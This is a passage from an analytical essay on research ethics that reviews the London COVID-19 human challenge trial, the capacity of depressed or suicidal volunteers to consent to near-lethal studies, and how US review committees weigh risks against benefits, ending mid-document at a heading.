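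Testing older volunteers would have had a scientific advantage, because they belong to the group that most needs a vaccine. Steuwer nevertheless rejects trials with people at high risk. Such a trial might achieve nothing if the vaccine failed, if a trial with young people would have been as informative, or if a field trial would have been as quick. But a failed vaccine or a quick field trial would also make a trial with young volunteers pointless, and Steuwer accepts those trials, so his objection to older volunteers has to rest on their much higher risk and on the availability of a safer group. Jamrozik and colleagues similarly would consider older people only after trials in the young had gone well, and only if no safer study could provide the information. Researchers had already followed this order with respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections.

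For more dangerous viruses, Steuwer also suggests using a lower dose and more people. Suppose a virus kills 10% of those it infects and researchers need 30 infections among unvaccinated volunteers. With a dose that infects 60%, they need 50 people, each with a 6% risk of death. With a dose that infects 10%, they need 300 people, each with a 1% risk. The expected number of deaths is three either way, unless a smaller dose also causes milder illness, and for COVID-19 the evidence on that is disputed.

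Steuwer thinks the lower dose is still an improvement, because it spreads the danger more fairly and requires no excessive sacrifice from anyone. Unlike a lottery among volunteers, it makes the exposure itself less dangerous, but a committee that mainly wants to prevent deaths has little reason to care about this difference. The method also works only for some kinds of danger. It would not work for surgery, for example, because performing only part of an operation does not reduce the risk proportionally.

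### Objections and replies

The case for a challenge trial depended on speed, and some scientists doubted from the start that it would be fast. Solbakk and colleagues cite an estimate that a reliable method of infecting volunteers might take one to two years to develop, when vaccines were about to enter field trials. Researchers would first have to produce a suitable stock of the virus and find the right dose. Eyal and colleagues had answered that this work could begin while the vaccines were still in earlier tests. That is true, but someone would then have to pay for the preparations before knowing whether a challenge trial would be necessary.

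A challenge trial also gives researchers very little information about side effects, which a field trial would collect. Steuwer considers whether researchers could save time by offering a successful vaccine to a million registered volunteers instead of first testing it on about 3,000 elderly people. This would reveal rarer side effects, such as the blood clots that followed about one in 100,000 COVID-19 vaccinations, but it would also expose many more people to the vaccine before its dangers were known.

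Critics also objected that a vaccine that protects a 25-year-old may not protect an 85-year-old. Supporters replied that researchers could compare immune responses in the two groups, and that vaccinating the young would protect the old indirectly. In 2020, neither approach was certain to work. The comparison is useful only if researchers know which immune response indicates protection, and a vaccine may prevent illness without stopping people from spreading the virus. A trial in the young would still have helped researchers choose among the more than 100 vaccine candidates that already existed.

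The most serious safety worry was about harms that nobody had yet seen. Solbakk and colleagues distinguish risk, where we know the possible outcomes and how likely they are, from ignorance, where we do not know all the outcomes. They argue that even experts were ignorant of COVID-19's long-term effects, so volunteers could hardly give informed consent. They also disliked the name "controlled human infection studies", which might suggest more control than researchers had.

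But volunteers can consent to a procedure that is not fully understood, as the Belmont commission recognised. Jamrozik and colleagues pointed out that researchers knew more about COVID-19 than they know about many new drugs before first testing them, because millions of people had already caught it. Still, nobody had caught it much more than a few months earlier, so this experience could not reveal harms that take years to appear. Researchers could only tell volunteers this, monitor them for a long time and promise compensation.

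Some critics thought the trial would be unacceptable without an effective treatment. Bull and colleagues replied that treatments seldom guarantee rescue. Dexamethasone, the steroid that helped the sickest patients, prevented only about one death for every eight people treated in the trial they cite. Malaria challenge studies rely on treating people before they become severely ill, because even very good drugs may fail after that. Researchers also run influenza challenge studies, although no antiviral drug reliably saves a patient whose heart becomes inflamed. The reply is convincing for COVID-19 in young adults, because so few of them would need rescuing, but it is less helpful for an infection that kills a large share of healthy people.

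Infected volunteers could endanger people who had not consented to any risk. The usual answer was to isolate volunteers until they were no longer infectious and give staff protective equipment. These precautions don't address competition for care. Eyal and colleagues promised volunteers priority for scarce life-saving resources, so if a volunteer took the last ventilator, another patient might die. Bull and colleagues mention a fairer proposal, which would give volunteers priority only over patients with a similar chance of recovery. The problem would rarely arise with 100 young volunteers, but the promise made the trial safer for them partly by increasing the risk to other patients.

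Finally, a death in a challenge trial might have damaged public trust in vaccines. Chappell questions whether this justifies forgoing a trial's benefits, since that would mean failing to save innocent people in order to protect others from the results of their own distrust. Steuwer answers that when vaccination rates fall, diseases spread more easily and everybody suffers.

In October 2020, Barker, Collet and colleagues showed 2,441 British adults a short animation about human challenge studies and then surveyed them (*Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*, 2022). Of these, 69% agreed that a trial should go ahead, but only 33% would have been willing to take part. About three quarters thought that payment might lead people in financial difficulty to volunteer without fully considering the risks. In a focus group, one person feared that the public would lose confidence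 if the trial promised a great deal and achieved nothing.

The survey shows that a well-explained trial could have majority support. It does not reliably predict how people would have reacted to a death, because nobody had died and 78% of respondents had not heard of the idea before.

### The trial in London

The first trial began at the Royal Free Hospital in London on 6 March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating people. Daniel Sulmasy, director of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, told Discover that "1Day Sooner turned out to be three days later". The trial's main aim was to find a dose for later trials that would infect more than half of the volunteers without making them very ill, and it did not test a vaccine itself.

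Killingley, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, describe how cautiously the trial proceeded. Nearly 27,000 people registered interest. After screening for anything that might make COVID-19 more dangerous, the team chose 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 and put a small amount of an early strain of the virus into their noses. The team exposed three people first, then seven more. These ten were to receive the antiviral drug remdesivir as soon as tests confirmed an infection. After an independent board had examined their results, the team continued without preventive remdesivir. Volunteers stayed in single rooms for at least two weeks and were paid up to £4,565 for their time and inconvenience.

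Two of the 36 volunteers turned out to have antibodies already. Eighteen of the other 34 (53%) became infected, so the researchers did not need to try a higher dose. Sixteen of the 18 had mild or moderate symptoms and two had none. Seven had a fever. Nobody had a serious adverse event or signs of lung disease, and nobody needed rescue treatment.

Loss of smell was the main lasting problem. It affected 15 of the 18 infected volunteers to some degree, and nine temporarily lost their sense of smell completely. Most improved within a month. After six months, five still reported some disturbance, but only one had a measurable loss, and that person was improving.

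Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, found a less visible effect. Volunteers did 11 computer tasks before exposure and repeated them for a year. The infected group scored slightly lower, relative to its starting point, than the group that did not become infected. Trender and colleagues had expected the difference to disappear within a year, but it remained at the last visit. It was largest in tests of memory and planning. None of the volunteers reported lasting problems with their thinking.

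This result is not very precise because one group had 18 people and the other had 16. The data are compatible with a difference at one year of anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. The researchers exposed everyone, so they could not choose at random who would become infected, and the two groups may have differed in some other way. Still, the study has an advantage over most research on COVID-19 and cognition because the researchers tested everyone's cognition before anyone was infected.

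After other scientists criticised the ethics of the trial, two of its researchers, Chiu and Hampshire (2025), defended it in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*. They wrote that at least a year of follow-up had found no serious adverse events and no lasting effects that the participants noticed. This is reassuring, but it sounds a little neater than the earlier report, in which a few volunteers were slow to recover their sense of smell. More recent papers, including *Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection* (2025) and *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2026), examine the volunteers' immune responses rather than their long-term health.

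### Were the volunteers harmed?

The volunteers were harmed, but not seriously as far as anyone knows. Half of those exposed became infected, most of the infected had unpleasant symptoms for some days, and a few had a disturbed sense of smell for months. The small difference in test scores might be a further harm, although nobody noticed it in daily life.

Some volunteers would have caught COVID-19 anyway, but this was a weaker excuse for infecting them in 2021 than in 2020. Britain opened vaccination to all adults in June 2021, while the trial was still enrolling people. Without the trial, a volunteer might have been vaccinated before being exposed to the virus, rather than just catching the same infection a few months later.

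The volunteers' good health is also only weak evidence that the trial was safe. If each of the 18 infected volunteers had faced a 10% chance of serious harm, there would still have been a 15% chance that none of them was seriously harmed. The evidence that the risk was low came mainly from the millions of people who had caught the virus naturally.

### Did it save time?

The challenge trials did not speed up vaccine development as promised. Field trials had already shown that several vaccines worked, partly because the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers did not have to wait long for infections. The rapid spread removed much of the advantage of infecting people deliberately.

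The trial did produce other knowledge. Killingley and colleagues found that volunteers had detectable virus within about two days of exposure, and that even people without symptoms could carry large amounts of it. Using a model, they estimated that someone who took a rapid home test twice a week would usually discover an infection before producing 70–80% of the infectious virus. Later guidance from the Pan American Health Organization, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, cites such data as a contribution of the COVID-19 studies. These results were useful, but much less so than getting a vaccine several months early, which might have saved many thousands of lives.

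Testing later vaccines quickly with challenge trials also proved difficult. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (2024) reports a second British study, in which researchers exposed 36 people who already had some immunity to the virus. Nobody developed a sustained infection, even at doses up to 10,000 times as large as the one in the first trial. A vaccine trial needs a placebo group that can become infected. Such volunteers were hard to find once most people had immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, so the method could have been most useful only for quite a short period.

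### Would earlier approval have helped?

A supporter can argue that the trial failed to save time only because institutions hesitated too long. More than eleven months passed between Eyal and colleagues' proposal and the first exposure. Most of that time passed while institutions debated whether to hold a trial, consulted the public and prepared the virus and the site. The final approval was not the main delay, since the protocol that the ethics committee approved is dated 16 February 2021 and the study began less than three weeks later. Faster approval would have helped only if the preparations had also started sooner.

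Suppose the team had exposed its first volunteers in August 2020. Enrolling everyone in the dose study actually took four months, so at that pace it would have finished in December, when field-tested vaccines were already arriving. A more urgent study might have needed only one month, because the first dose of virus worked. Researchers could then have given volunteers two vaccine doses in September, exposed them in late October and had a result in November, the same month Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their field trials.

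To save two months, researchers would probably have had to infect the first volunteers by June, with very little time to prepare the virus. They would also have needed a separate safety study with thousands of people, and enough doses ready for use. Saving a month or two was possible, and even one month mattered at that stage of the pandemic. But nearly everything would have had to go well, even with a more willing ethics committee.

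In my timetable, the challenge trial finishes after the field trials or only slightly before them, because the field trials were so fast. Nobody could have known in March 2020 how fast they would be.

Preparing a challenge trial in the spring of 2020 was reasonable insurance, because the field trials might have taken much longer if lockdowns had kept infections low. By March 2021 that insurance was no longer needed, and the researchers had to justify infecting people by what they would learn about the disease and by the possible use of the method in later trials.

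### From a mild infection to a lethal experiment

The episode is most relevant to premise 3, which requires that no safer route would do as well in time. Supporters of the challenge trial underestimated the ordinary alternative, even though they were well informed, the threat was obvious, and the method had worked for other diseases. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to ask for detailed timetables of both routes before accepting that only the dangerous one is fast enough.

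The COVID-19 challenge trials did not really test premise 5. A 50% risk of death is more than 1,600 times the 0.03% that the WHO guidance estimated for young adults. Steuwer rejects extreme sacrifices but regards joining a trial of healthy young people as a moderate sacrifice, and most supporters of an upper limit on risk could agree with him. Much of the dispute in 2020 was about facts, such as how dangerous the virus was and how long a trial would take. People could agree on all the facts about a near-lethal study and still disagree about whether consent makes it permissible.

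Many of the precautions in London would also be less useful in such a study. The London team could start with three volunteers and wait because it had good reason to expect all three to recover. If a procedure kills half of the people who undergo it, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the first three will die. The monitoring board would already expect a death, so it could not treat one as a signal to stop without abandoning the study. Unlike anyone in London, the board would have to decide in advance how many deaths to accept.

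## Consent from people who are suicidal or mentally ill

Premise 4 of the argument from catastrophe requires valid consent, which is hardest to establish when a volunteer's willingness to risk death may be a symptom of illness. A defender of the argument might still think suicidal people are ideal volunteers for near-lethal research, because people who want to die seem to lose less than others if an experiment kills them.

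A wish to die is a poor measure of what a person would lose by dying. Suppose a 30-year-old has 50 more years to live and is suicidal for the first six months. The wish to die lasts for 1% of that time, while a lethal experiment would take away all of it. Wanting to die is also different from wanting to take part in research, and someone can agree to a study because they want to die, without caring about its purpose.

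### Fuller's proposal

In a 2017 essay for the IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller argued that enhancement research will make real progress only when scientists can observe people using the treatments. He complained that research codes still "dwell in the shadow of the Nuremberg Trials" and therefore set too high a standard for informed consent. The only obvious reason he saw for that standard was the cost of insurance. He proposed lifting the taboo on suicide so that people who know their survival is very uncertain could join an experiment, with limited liability for the institution that runs it.

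Fuller's volunteer is more like a soldier than a suicidal patient. He was inspired by the philosopher William James, who said in a 1906 lecture that people's willingness to risk their lives in war has some value and needs a more productive outlet. Fuller did not propose recruiting people because they were depressed or wanted to die. But he would presume that individuals can set their own level of risk "until proven otherwise", and a research team relying on this presumption could easily enrol people whose judgement was impaired by illness. He accepted that the exploitation of poor volunteers might get worse, and that nobody had settled who would be liable for a volunteer who was severely harmed but survived.

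Given the comparison with soldiers, "suicide" is a misleading word for what Fuller wants to permit, because most soldiers hope to come home. An army should worry about a recruit who does not. Savulescu and Wilkinson's nursing-home volunteer who wishes to die is closer to the claim discussed here, but they did not treat that wish as a qualification for taking part.

### Four abilities and a test

The four abilities that make up decision-making capacity come from a model by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, summarise. Applied to a dangerous study, they are:

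1. Understanding: the volunteer can explain what the researchers will do and that it may be fatal.
2. Appreciation: the volunteer accepts that this could really happen to them, and not only to other people.
3. Reasoning: the volunteer can compare joining with declining and think through the consequences of each.
4. Expressing a choice: the volunteer can state a decision.

Someone who seriously lacks any one of these abilities may be unable to consent. The abilities come in degrees, but an assessor has to judge a person either able or unable to consent, and so must decide how much ability is enough. The assessor makes this judgment about a particular choice, so a person may be able to decide about taking an antidepressant but not about experimental brain surgery.

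The most widely used test of capacity to consent to research is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). An interviewer explains the study, asks the volunteer about it, and scores the answers, with up to 26 points for understanding, 6 for appreciation and 8 for reasoning. The scores inform a clinician's judgement but do not replace it.

In 2004, Cohen and colleagues used this test in a study of 22 inpatients with major depression, 21 inpatients with schizophrenia and 21 people from the community. They asked everyone to consider two imaginary studies, a lower-risk one that might benefit participants medically and a higher-risk one that would not. The depressed patients did somewhat worse on the test than the community group, but most scored well and could tell which study was riskier. They were six times as likely as the community group to decline the lower-risk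 study and 1.4 times as likely to decline the higher-risk one. The patients with schizophrenia had lower scores and declined even more often.

These refusals are evidence against the idea that depressed people will agree to anything dangerous. But the difference between the patients and healthy people was largest for the study that might have helped the patients, which hopelessness about treatment could explain as well as caution could. The difference may have been smaller for the riskier study only because many healthy people declined it too.

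In *Willingness and Competence of Depressed and Schizophrenic Inpatients to Consent to Research*, a commentary on the experiment, Appelbaum (2004) advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. The groups were small, and he mentions only six people with schizophrenia when discussing test performance. The choices were also hypothetical. A healthy person could say yes to please a friendly research assistant, knowing they would not be held to it, whereas a psychiatric patient might expect a real invitation. The experiment also did not examine whether people chose freely or in line with their own values.

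Hindmarch and colleagues collected the studies of depression and capacity published up to early 2012. Most concerned consent to treatment, and the results varied widely:

| Patients with depression | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 inpatients | Early version of the MacArthur test | 24% impaired in at least one ability |
| 96 inpatients referred for electroconvulsive therapy | Doctor's own judgement | 22% lacked capacity |
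| 67 inpatients | Clinical judgement guided by the test | 31% lacked capacity |
| 35 inpatients | Doctor's own judgement | 3% lacked capacity |
| The same 35 inpatients | Various cut-off scores on the test | 3% to 20% impaired |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how ill the patients were and how researchers judged their capacity. Even at the highest figure, about two thirds of depressed inpatients could decide about their own treatment. But the ability to decide about treatment is an imperfect guide to the ability to decide about research, and the review found only two studies that tested consent to research, Cohen's and one of 26 women with moderate depression who were living at home. Most of the women scored well throughout. *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment*, an editorial on the study of these women, warned that the result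 might not apply to people with more severe depression or psychosis.

More recently, Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, tested 60 depressed inpatients in France, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some time in their lives. Those 33 had a median reasoning score of 4 out of 8, compared with 7 for the others. The two groups still differed in reasoning, appreciation and expressing a choice after the researchers adjusted for the severity of depression.

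The study was about treatment, and a past attempt does not mean someone is suicidal now. The same psychiatrist asked about past attempts and scored the interviews, so knowing a patient's history could have influenced the scores. A committee should still take the result seriously, because it suggests that data on depressed people in general may overstate the capacity of those who have been suicidal.

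### Not caring about the risk

Even a good score may not show that a depressed person can consent. The test's measure of appreciation comes from American court rulings made when patients' right to refuse antipsychotic drugs was a major legal issue. It works best for people who have delusions or deny that they are ill. Depression is harder to detect because a depressed person's reasons often sound sensible. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a severely depressed man, John Smith, who refused treatment for a serious but treatable lung condition and died without anyone having tried to treat his depression.

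They also describe Jodi Halpern's work on patients so certain of a bleak future that no evidence can change their minds. Such a patient may appear to weigh the options but can reach only one conclusion. The scoring rules of the treatment version of the test allow an interviewer to give no points when severe depression distorts an answer, but they offer little guidance on how to recognise this.

The philosopher Carl Elliott argued in 1997 that severely depressed people may lack capacity even if they appreciate the risks of a study. They may accept that it could kill them and not care. Elliott thought that people have capacity only if we can hold them accountable for their decision. This requires that the decision reflect who they really are and that they have at least a minimal concern for their own welfare. If he is right, suicidal volunteers often fail premise 4 because of the indifference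 that made them seem suitable.

The conventional view is more optimistic and holds that depressed people can usually consent unless they are also psychotic. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) traces this view to early 19th-century psychiatry, which treated depression as a disorder of mood and not of the mind. Hindmarch and colleagues take Elliott more seriously but doubt that concern for oneself is a separate ability, since a broad idea of appreciation could include it. They also find it unclear how a lack of such concern differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not remove a person's capacity.

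Elliott's condition does not exclude people who risk their lives for others. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child does not lack capacity. She puts the child's life before her own, but she is not indifferent to her own, because she would use a safer door if there were one. An assessor could similarly ask research volunteers whether they would prefer an equally useful but less dangerous version of the study. Someone who prefers the danger, or does not care, is probably not making a sacrifice for humanity. A volunteer could guess which answer the assessor wanted, so this question could only be one part of a longer assessment.

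More recent writers have not agreed on a replacement for the four abilities. Hawkins (2023) argues that nobody has made a promising proposal for adapting the framework to such cases, and that we must first rethink what a capacity assessment is meant to determine.

*Consent, decisional capacity and guardianship in mental health research* (2023) describes a team that decided against standardised tests because some depressed patients score well on the MacCAT-CR but still weigh risks poorly. Instead, the team asked the clinician who knew each patient to judge capacity. That clinician may notice changes in a patient's values that a stranger would miss. However, the team recognised that because patients' own doctors were inviting them to join, some might feel they had to agree to receive care.

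### Hope and misunderstanding

Trials of deep brain stimulation for depression usually enroll people whom other treatments have failed, and these people may expect too much from the electrodes that surgeons implant in their brains. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (2018) reports that researchers have found depressed participants who mistake the research for treatment designed for their own benefit, an error called therapeutic misconception. The review recommends testing volunteers' capacity to consent and telling them that the device may not work and may have to be removed. It also warns that stimulation can cause hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, so someone who could consent before the operation may be less able to make decisions after it.

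*Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (2021), an interview study of patients and caregivers, reports that about a fifth of people with depression do not respond to existing treatments. The title suggests how a trial of brain surgery can look to these patients. They do have something to lose, because surgery can make their lives worse. But desperate hope does not by itself invalidate consent. If it did, few people with advanced cancer could join a trial.

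These trials offer a chance of relief, which offsets some of the risk. A near-lethal enhancement study would offer depressed volunteers no treatment, but some might hope that changing their brain would end their depression. Researchers would have to look for this false hope as well as indifference to death.

### Stricter standards for riskier choices

A committee could require more decision-making capacity for more dangerous studies. Under a fixed standard, a person with enough capacity to consent to a questionnaire also has enough to consent to brain surgery. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on whether the standard should depend on risk. For riskier decisions, 22 supported a higher threshold, and another 12 supported keeping the threshold fixed but requiring stronger evidence that a person meets it.

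In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) defend a threshold for capacity that varies with risk. In a supplement, they picture a scale of abilities from 0 (someone in a coma) to 100 (perfect abilities). People near either end are easy to judge, but in the zone of uncertainty between them, any threshold will sometimes exclude people who have capacity and sometimes accept people who lack it. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful acceptances but causes more wrongful exclusions.

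Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people with depression apply to join a study, and 60 of them lack capacity to consent. The ordinary threshold for capacity wrongly accepts 12 of these 60 and wrongly excludes 14 of the other 140. A stricter threshold wrongly accepts 3 and wrongly excludes 56. For a questionnaire, the ordinary threshold is clearly better. But if the study carries a 50% risk of death, six people who had not validly consented would die on average under the ordinary threshold, compared with one or two under the stricter one. The stricter threshold would deny 42 more people with capacity the opportunity to take part, but they would not die in the study.

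Critics call this paternalism. If an assessor can raise the threshold whenever a choice seems too dangerous, the promise to respect every capable person's decision means little. *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder who was assessed as lacking the capacity to choose what to eat. After a therapist found that her risk of choking was lower than expected, a psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. If her abilities had not changed, the assessments may not have been about her abilities.

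Another common objection is that a patient might have the capacity to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it, because refusing is riskier. In practice, the doctor's recommendation then always prevails. In a near-lethal study, joining is the riskier choice, so a volunteer might have the capacity to decline but not to join. This may be just as strange in theory, but it never leads a surgeon to operate on someone who has refused.

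A stricter threshold for capacity is therefore easier to defend in dangerous research than in treatment, but it helps only if the test detects the volunteer's impairment. If Elliott is right that someone can fully understand the risks and not care about dying, requiring a higher score on a test of understanding will not exclude that person. If Segal and Wendler are right about the limits of consent, even a volunteer who passes every test may be unable to make a 50% risk of death permissible by consenting to it.

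### How suicidal wishes change

Capacity can return within weeks. Hindmarch and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric inpatients in which those with depression were more likely than those with schizophrenia to have regained capacity after a month of treatment. Only 16 of the patients had depression, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Most people who consider suicide do not die by it. *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, guidance from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that 10.6 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2017. About 1.4 million made a nonfatal attempt, and just over 47,000 people died by suicide. That is roughly one death for every 225 adults who seriously considered it, and one for every 30 who survived an attempt. These figures cover a single year, and a lethal study would probably attract the people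 at greatest risk, but many of the people it killed would otherwise have lived, and some would have recovered.

An obvious safeguard is to wait until the person is well enough to consent, and there is usually time for this when the catastrophe is expected decades from now. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression*, the plan for a drug trial, gives an example. Someone who lacked capacity could enter the first phase, in which everyone received treatment, if they were willing and a representative consented for them. They could join the later randomised phase only after their symptoms had largely gone and they could consent for themselves.

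If a person volunteers for a dangerous study while ill and still wants to join months after recovering, the illness is much less likely to explain the choice. Researchers who relied on suicidal volunteers would risk losing them if they used this safeguard, because treatment might end the wish to take part, so they would have an interest in their volunteers staying ill.

### How suicide researchers protect participants

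Researchers who test treatments for suicidal people have faced many of these problems. *Protection of Human Subjects in Intervention Research for Suicidal Behavior* (Oquendo, Stanley and colleagues, 2004) describes a drug trial for people with bipolar disorder. The researchers used surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcome of interest, so the trial did not depend on counting deaths. They allowed extra medication in an emergency, included psychological support and monitored participants closely. The paper also discusses a design in which everyone receives an effective treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo.

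NIMH advises researchers to tell volunteers that joining a study will not protect them from future suicidal behaviour. It also advises researchers to plan how they will respond to a crisis and how they will connect people with care when the study ends. NIMH recognises that researchers have a conflict of interest, because a researcher who admits that a participant is getting worse may lose that participant from the study. Someone independent may therefore need to make or check the decision.

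The Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock follows high-risk participants through a smartphone app. PRIM&R's *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD* explains that his team intervenes when a participant's risk rating reaches 8 out of 10. Nock accepts that others might choose a different number. He once paused his research to discuss intervention standards with committee members, lawyers, officials and people who had been suicidal.

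A study that sought suicidal people for a lethal procedure would reverse these protections, since a rating that would lead Nock's team to intervene would be a reason to enrol the person. The science might suffer too, because researchers need to know about early signs of a dangerous reaction to make the procedure safer, and a participant who hopes to die has a reason to hide them. Many participants might also survive with serious injuries, which neither they nor the researchers wanted.

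### The Markingson case

Protections can fail in an ordinary drug trial. Dan Markingson, a 27-year-old American diagnosed with schizophrenia, joined a trial comparing antipsychotic drugs and died by suicide about six months later, in 2004. According to IRB Advisor's *Clinical trial participant's suicide raises ethical questions for IRBs* (2008), the study's investigator had also diagnosed him. The same person judged whether Markingson could consent and whether he needed inpatient care.

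His mother, Mary Weiss, sued. She said her son had never been well enough to give informed consent, and that the investigator had made decisions for the convenience of the trial. In 2008, a judge ruled that the university had legal immunity and found no convincing evidence that the company's drug had caused the death. Weiss settled with the investigator for $75,000.

None of this shows that the trial caused Markingson's death or that he lacked capacity when he joined. But the investigator had a professional interest in keeping him in the study while making decisions that should have depended only on his welfare. In a near-lethal study, someone outside the team should assess capacity, with information from a clinician who knows the volunteer well. Patients held in hospital against their will need still more protection, since they may agree in the hope of release. American courts have considered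 this problem in cases about experimental brain surgery.

### The cost of excluding patients

Committees could avoid all these difficulties by keeping psychiatric patients out of research, but this would harm those patients. *Inclusion of Suicidal Individuals in Research Studies* (Courtet and Nobile, 2020) discusses an analysis by Ana Iltis and colleagues, who found that antidepressant trials almost always exclude suicidal people. Yet 45% to 70% of patients with depression have suicidal thoughts. Doctors therefore prescribe these drugs to many people unlike the trial participants, and there is some evidence that suicidal patients respond less well.

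Iltis and colleagues recommend assessing each person's capacity to consent instead of assuming they lack it. Researchers can also design safer studies. In a small trial of lithium and an antidepressant for severely suicidal outpatients, the researchers checked that each patient had support from family or friends, made emergency plans and telephoned often. Nobody attempted suicide during the trial. This shows that researchers can include such patients responsibly, though the trial was too small to prove that the precautions prevented attempts.

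Unlike a lethal experiment, these trials may produce results that help the participants or other people with the same illness. A committee can accept suicidal patients into research on suicide and still refuse to recruit them for a study likely to kill them. It has no good reason to exclude someone from dangerous research just because they were depressed ten years ago. In both cases, the committee has to judge whether this person can validly consent to this study now.

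### The comparison with assisted dying

A defender can draw an argument from the law on assisted dying:

1. In some countries, including the Netherlands, a doctor may end the life of a patient with a psychiatric illness who validly asks for it.
2. If these laws are morally sound, some people with a psychiatric illness can validly consent to certain death.
3. Anyone who can validly consent to certain death can validly consent to a risk of death.
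4. Some people who want to die can therefore validly consent to near-lethal research.

People who oppose these laws will reject the argument. For those who accept them, it shows that neither a psychiatric diagnosis nor a wish to die always makes consent invalid. The argument is weakest at step 3, because someone who asks for a peaceful death has not thereby agreed to a painful experiment, or to the possibility of surviving it with brain damage. Agreeing to those risks is a separate decision, and a person might be able to make one decision but not the other.

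The safeguards also differ. Dutch euthanasia law requires the doctor to be satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement and no reasonable alternative. An independent doctor must also see the patient. These conditions make sense because the death is meant to relieve the patient's own suffering. In a lethal study, the benefit goes to other people, and the researchers need the volunteer for their own purposes.

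Even these safeguards may not always work. Olié and colleagues cite a review of Dutch psychiatric cases in which 55% of the reports gave only an overall judgement of the patient's capacity. Many of the patients had refused treatments that might have helped. Olié and colleagues think proper testing could have prevented assisted deaths, though it is unclear from the reports how many patients would have failed a test. If doctors with nothing to gain sometimes assess capacity too superficially, researchers who need volunteers may do worse.

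The comparison is most persuasive when independent doctors have already approved a person for assisted dying and the person then asks to take part in research before dying. Organ donation after euthanasia, which the Netherlands permits, is a useful precedent. Doctors decide on the request to die separately from the donation, so the need for organs does not influence the decision. Research could work in the same way if the research team had no contact with the person before approval and the person could withdraw from the study, or decide to live, at any time.

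This arrangement might be acceptable for a short experiment, but it would supply few volunteers. It would be nearly useless for enhancement research, where scientists would want to study people's thinking for months or years. Someone who wants to die soon is unlikely to want years of follow-up, and anyone who changed their mind about dying would no longer belong to the group the arrangement was meant for.

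### Whom to ask first

Hans Jonas allowed exceptions in an emergency but still cared who should bear the risk. He held that researchers should look first for people who understand the purpose of a study, share it and are free to refuse, starting with scientists themselves. The more dependent or captive people are, the more reluctant researchers should be to ask them. Jonas also thought that patients should take part only in research on their own disease, and that a "hopeless" patient is not expendable.

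Jonas's order is the opposite of the one that the claim about suicidal volunteers implies. A person who joins a study in order to die does not share its purpose, and may depend heavily on the doctors asking them to take part. But Jonas's rule does not exclude anyone for having a diagnosis. A neuroscientist who has recovered from depression and believes in the research might come near the front of the order.

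One objection to Jonas's order is that it would leave too few volunteers for an urgent study. Many people volunteered for the COVID-19 challenge trials, but presumably far fewer would accept a 50% risk of death. If nobody who wanted to live would join a near-lethal study, that would be a reason to doubt its value. Well-informed people might not believe that the study would help save humanity, or might not think the chance is worth their lives. Recruiting people who want to die would fill the study without addressing why everyone else had refused.

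## What review committees have allowed and refused

A US review committee considering a proposal for a near-lethal study would apply a federal regulation, and would not have to settle the philosophical dispute about consent. It might also look at how other bodies had handled dangerous proposals. None of the bodies discussed here has considered a study meant to prevent human extinction, but several have had to decide what a large benefit can justify.

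### How the regulation counts benefits and harms

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, requires that risks to participants be reasonable in relation to any benefits they can expect and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result" (*Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021, section 46.111(a)(2), quoted from the eCFR). This wording lets a committee give little credit to a benefit that depends on a one-in-a-million success.

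Under the same paragraph, committees should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation gives the example of a study's effect on public policy, which East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduces. The clause presumably exists to stop committees from blocking a sound study of, say, drug use because they dislike the laws it might lead to.

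The clause causes trouble when a study might either avert a catastrophe or bring one about. The result of the invented study described earlier has a 90% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and a 10% chance of adding 1% to it. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, the possible improvement would save 72,000 lives in expectation and the possible harm would kill 80,000 people, so the study does more harm than good. But the harm comes from applying the knowledge, so a committee that follows the clause literally will leave it out of the risks and may count only the 72,000 lives saved.

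A committee could avoid this mistake by considering all the likely uses of the knowledge when it judges its importance. The clause restricts what counts as a risk, but it does not require anyone to exaggerate a benefit. The committee could also ignore both long-range benefits and long-range risks and ask only what scientists would learn. That would be even-handed, but the prospect of averting a catastrophe would then count for almost nothing.

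Someone other than the committee could also review the long-range dangers. The US government has separate policies for research on dangerous pathogens, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to tighten them. Those policies do not cover experiments that put electrodes in volunteers' brains.

### The Zika panel

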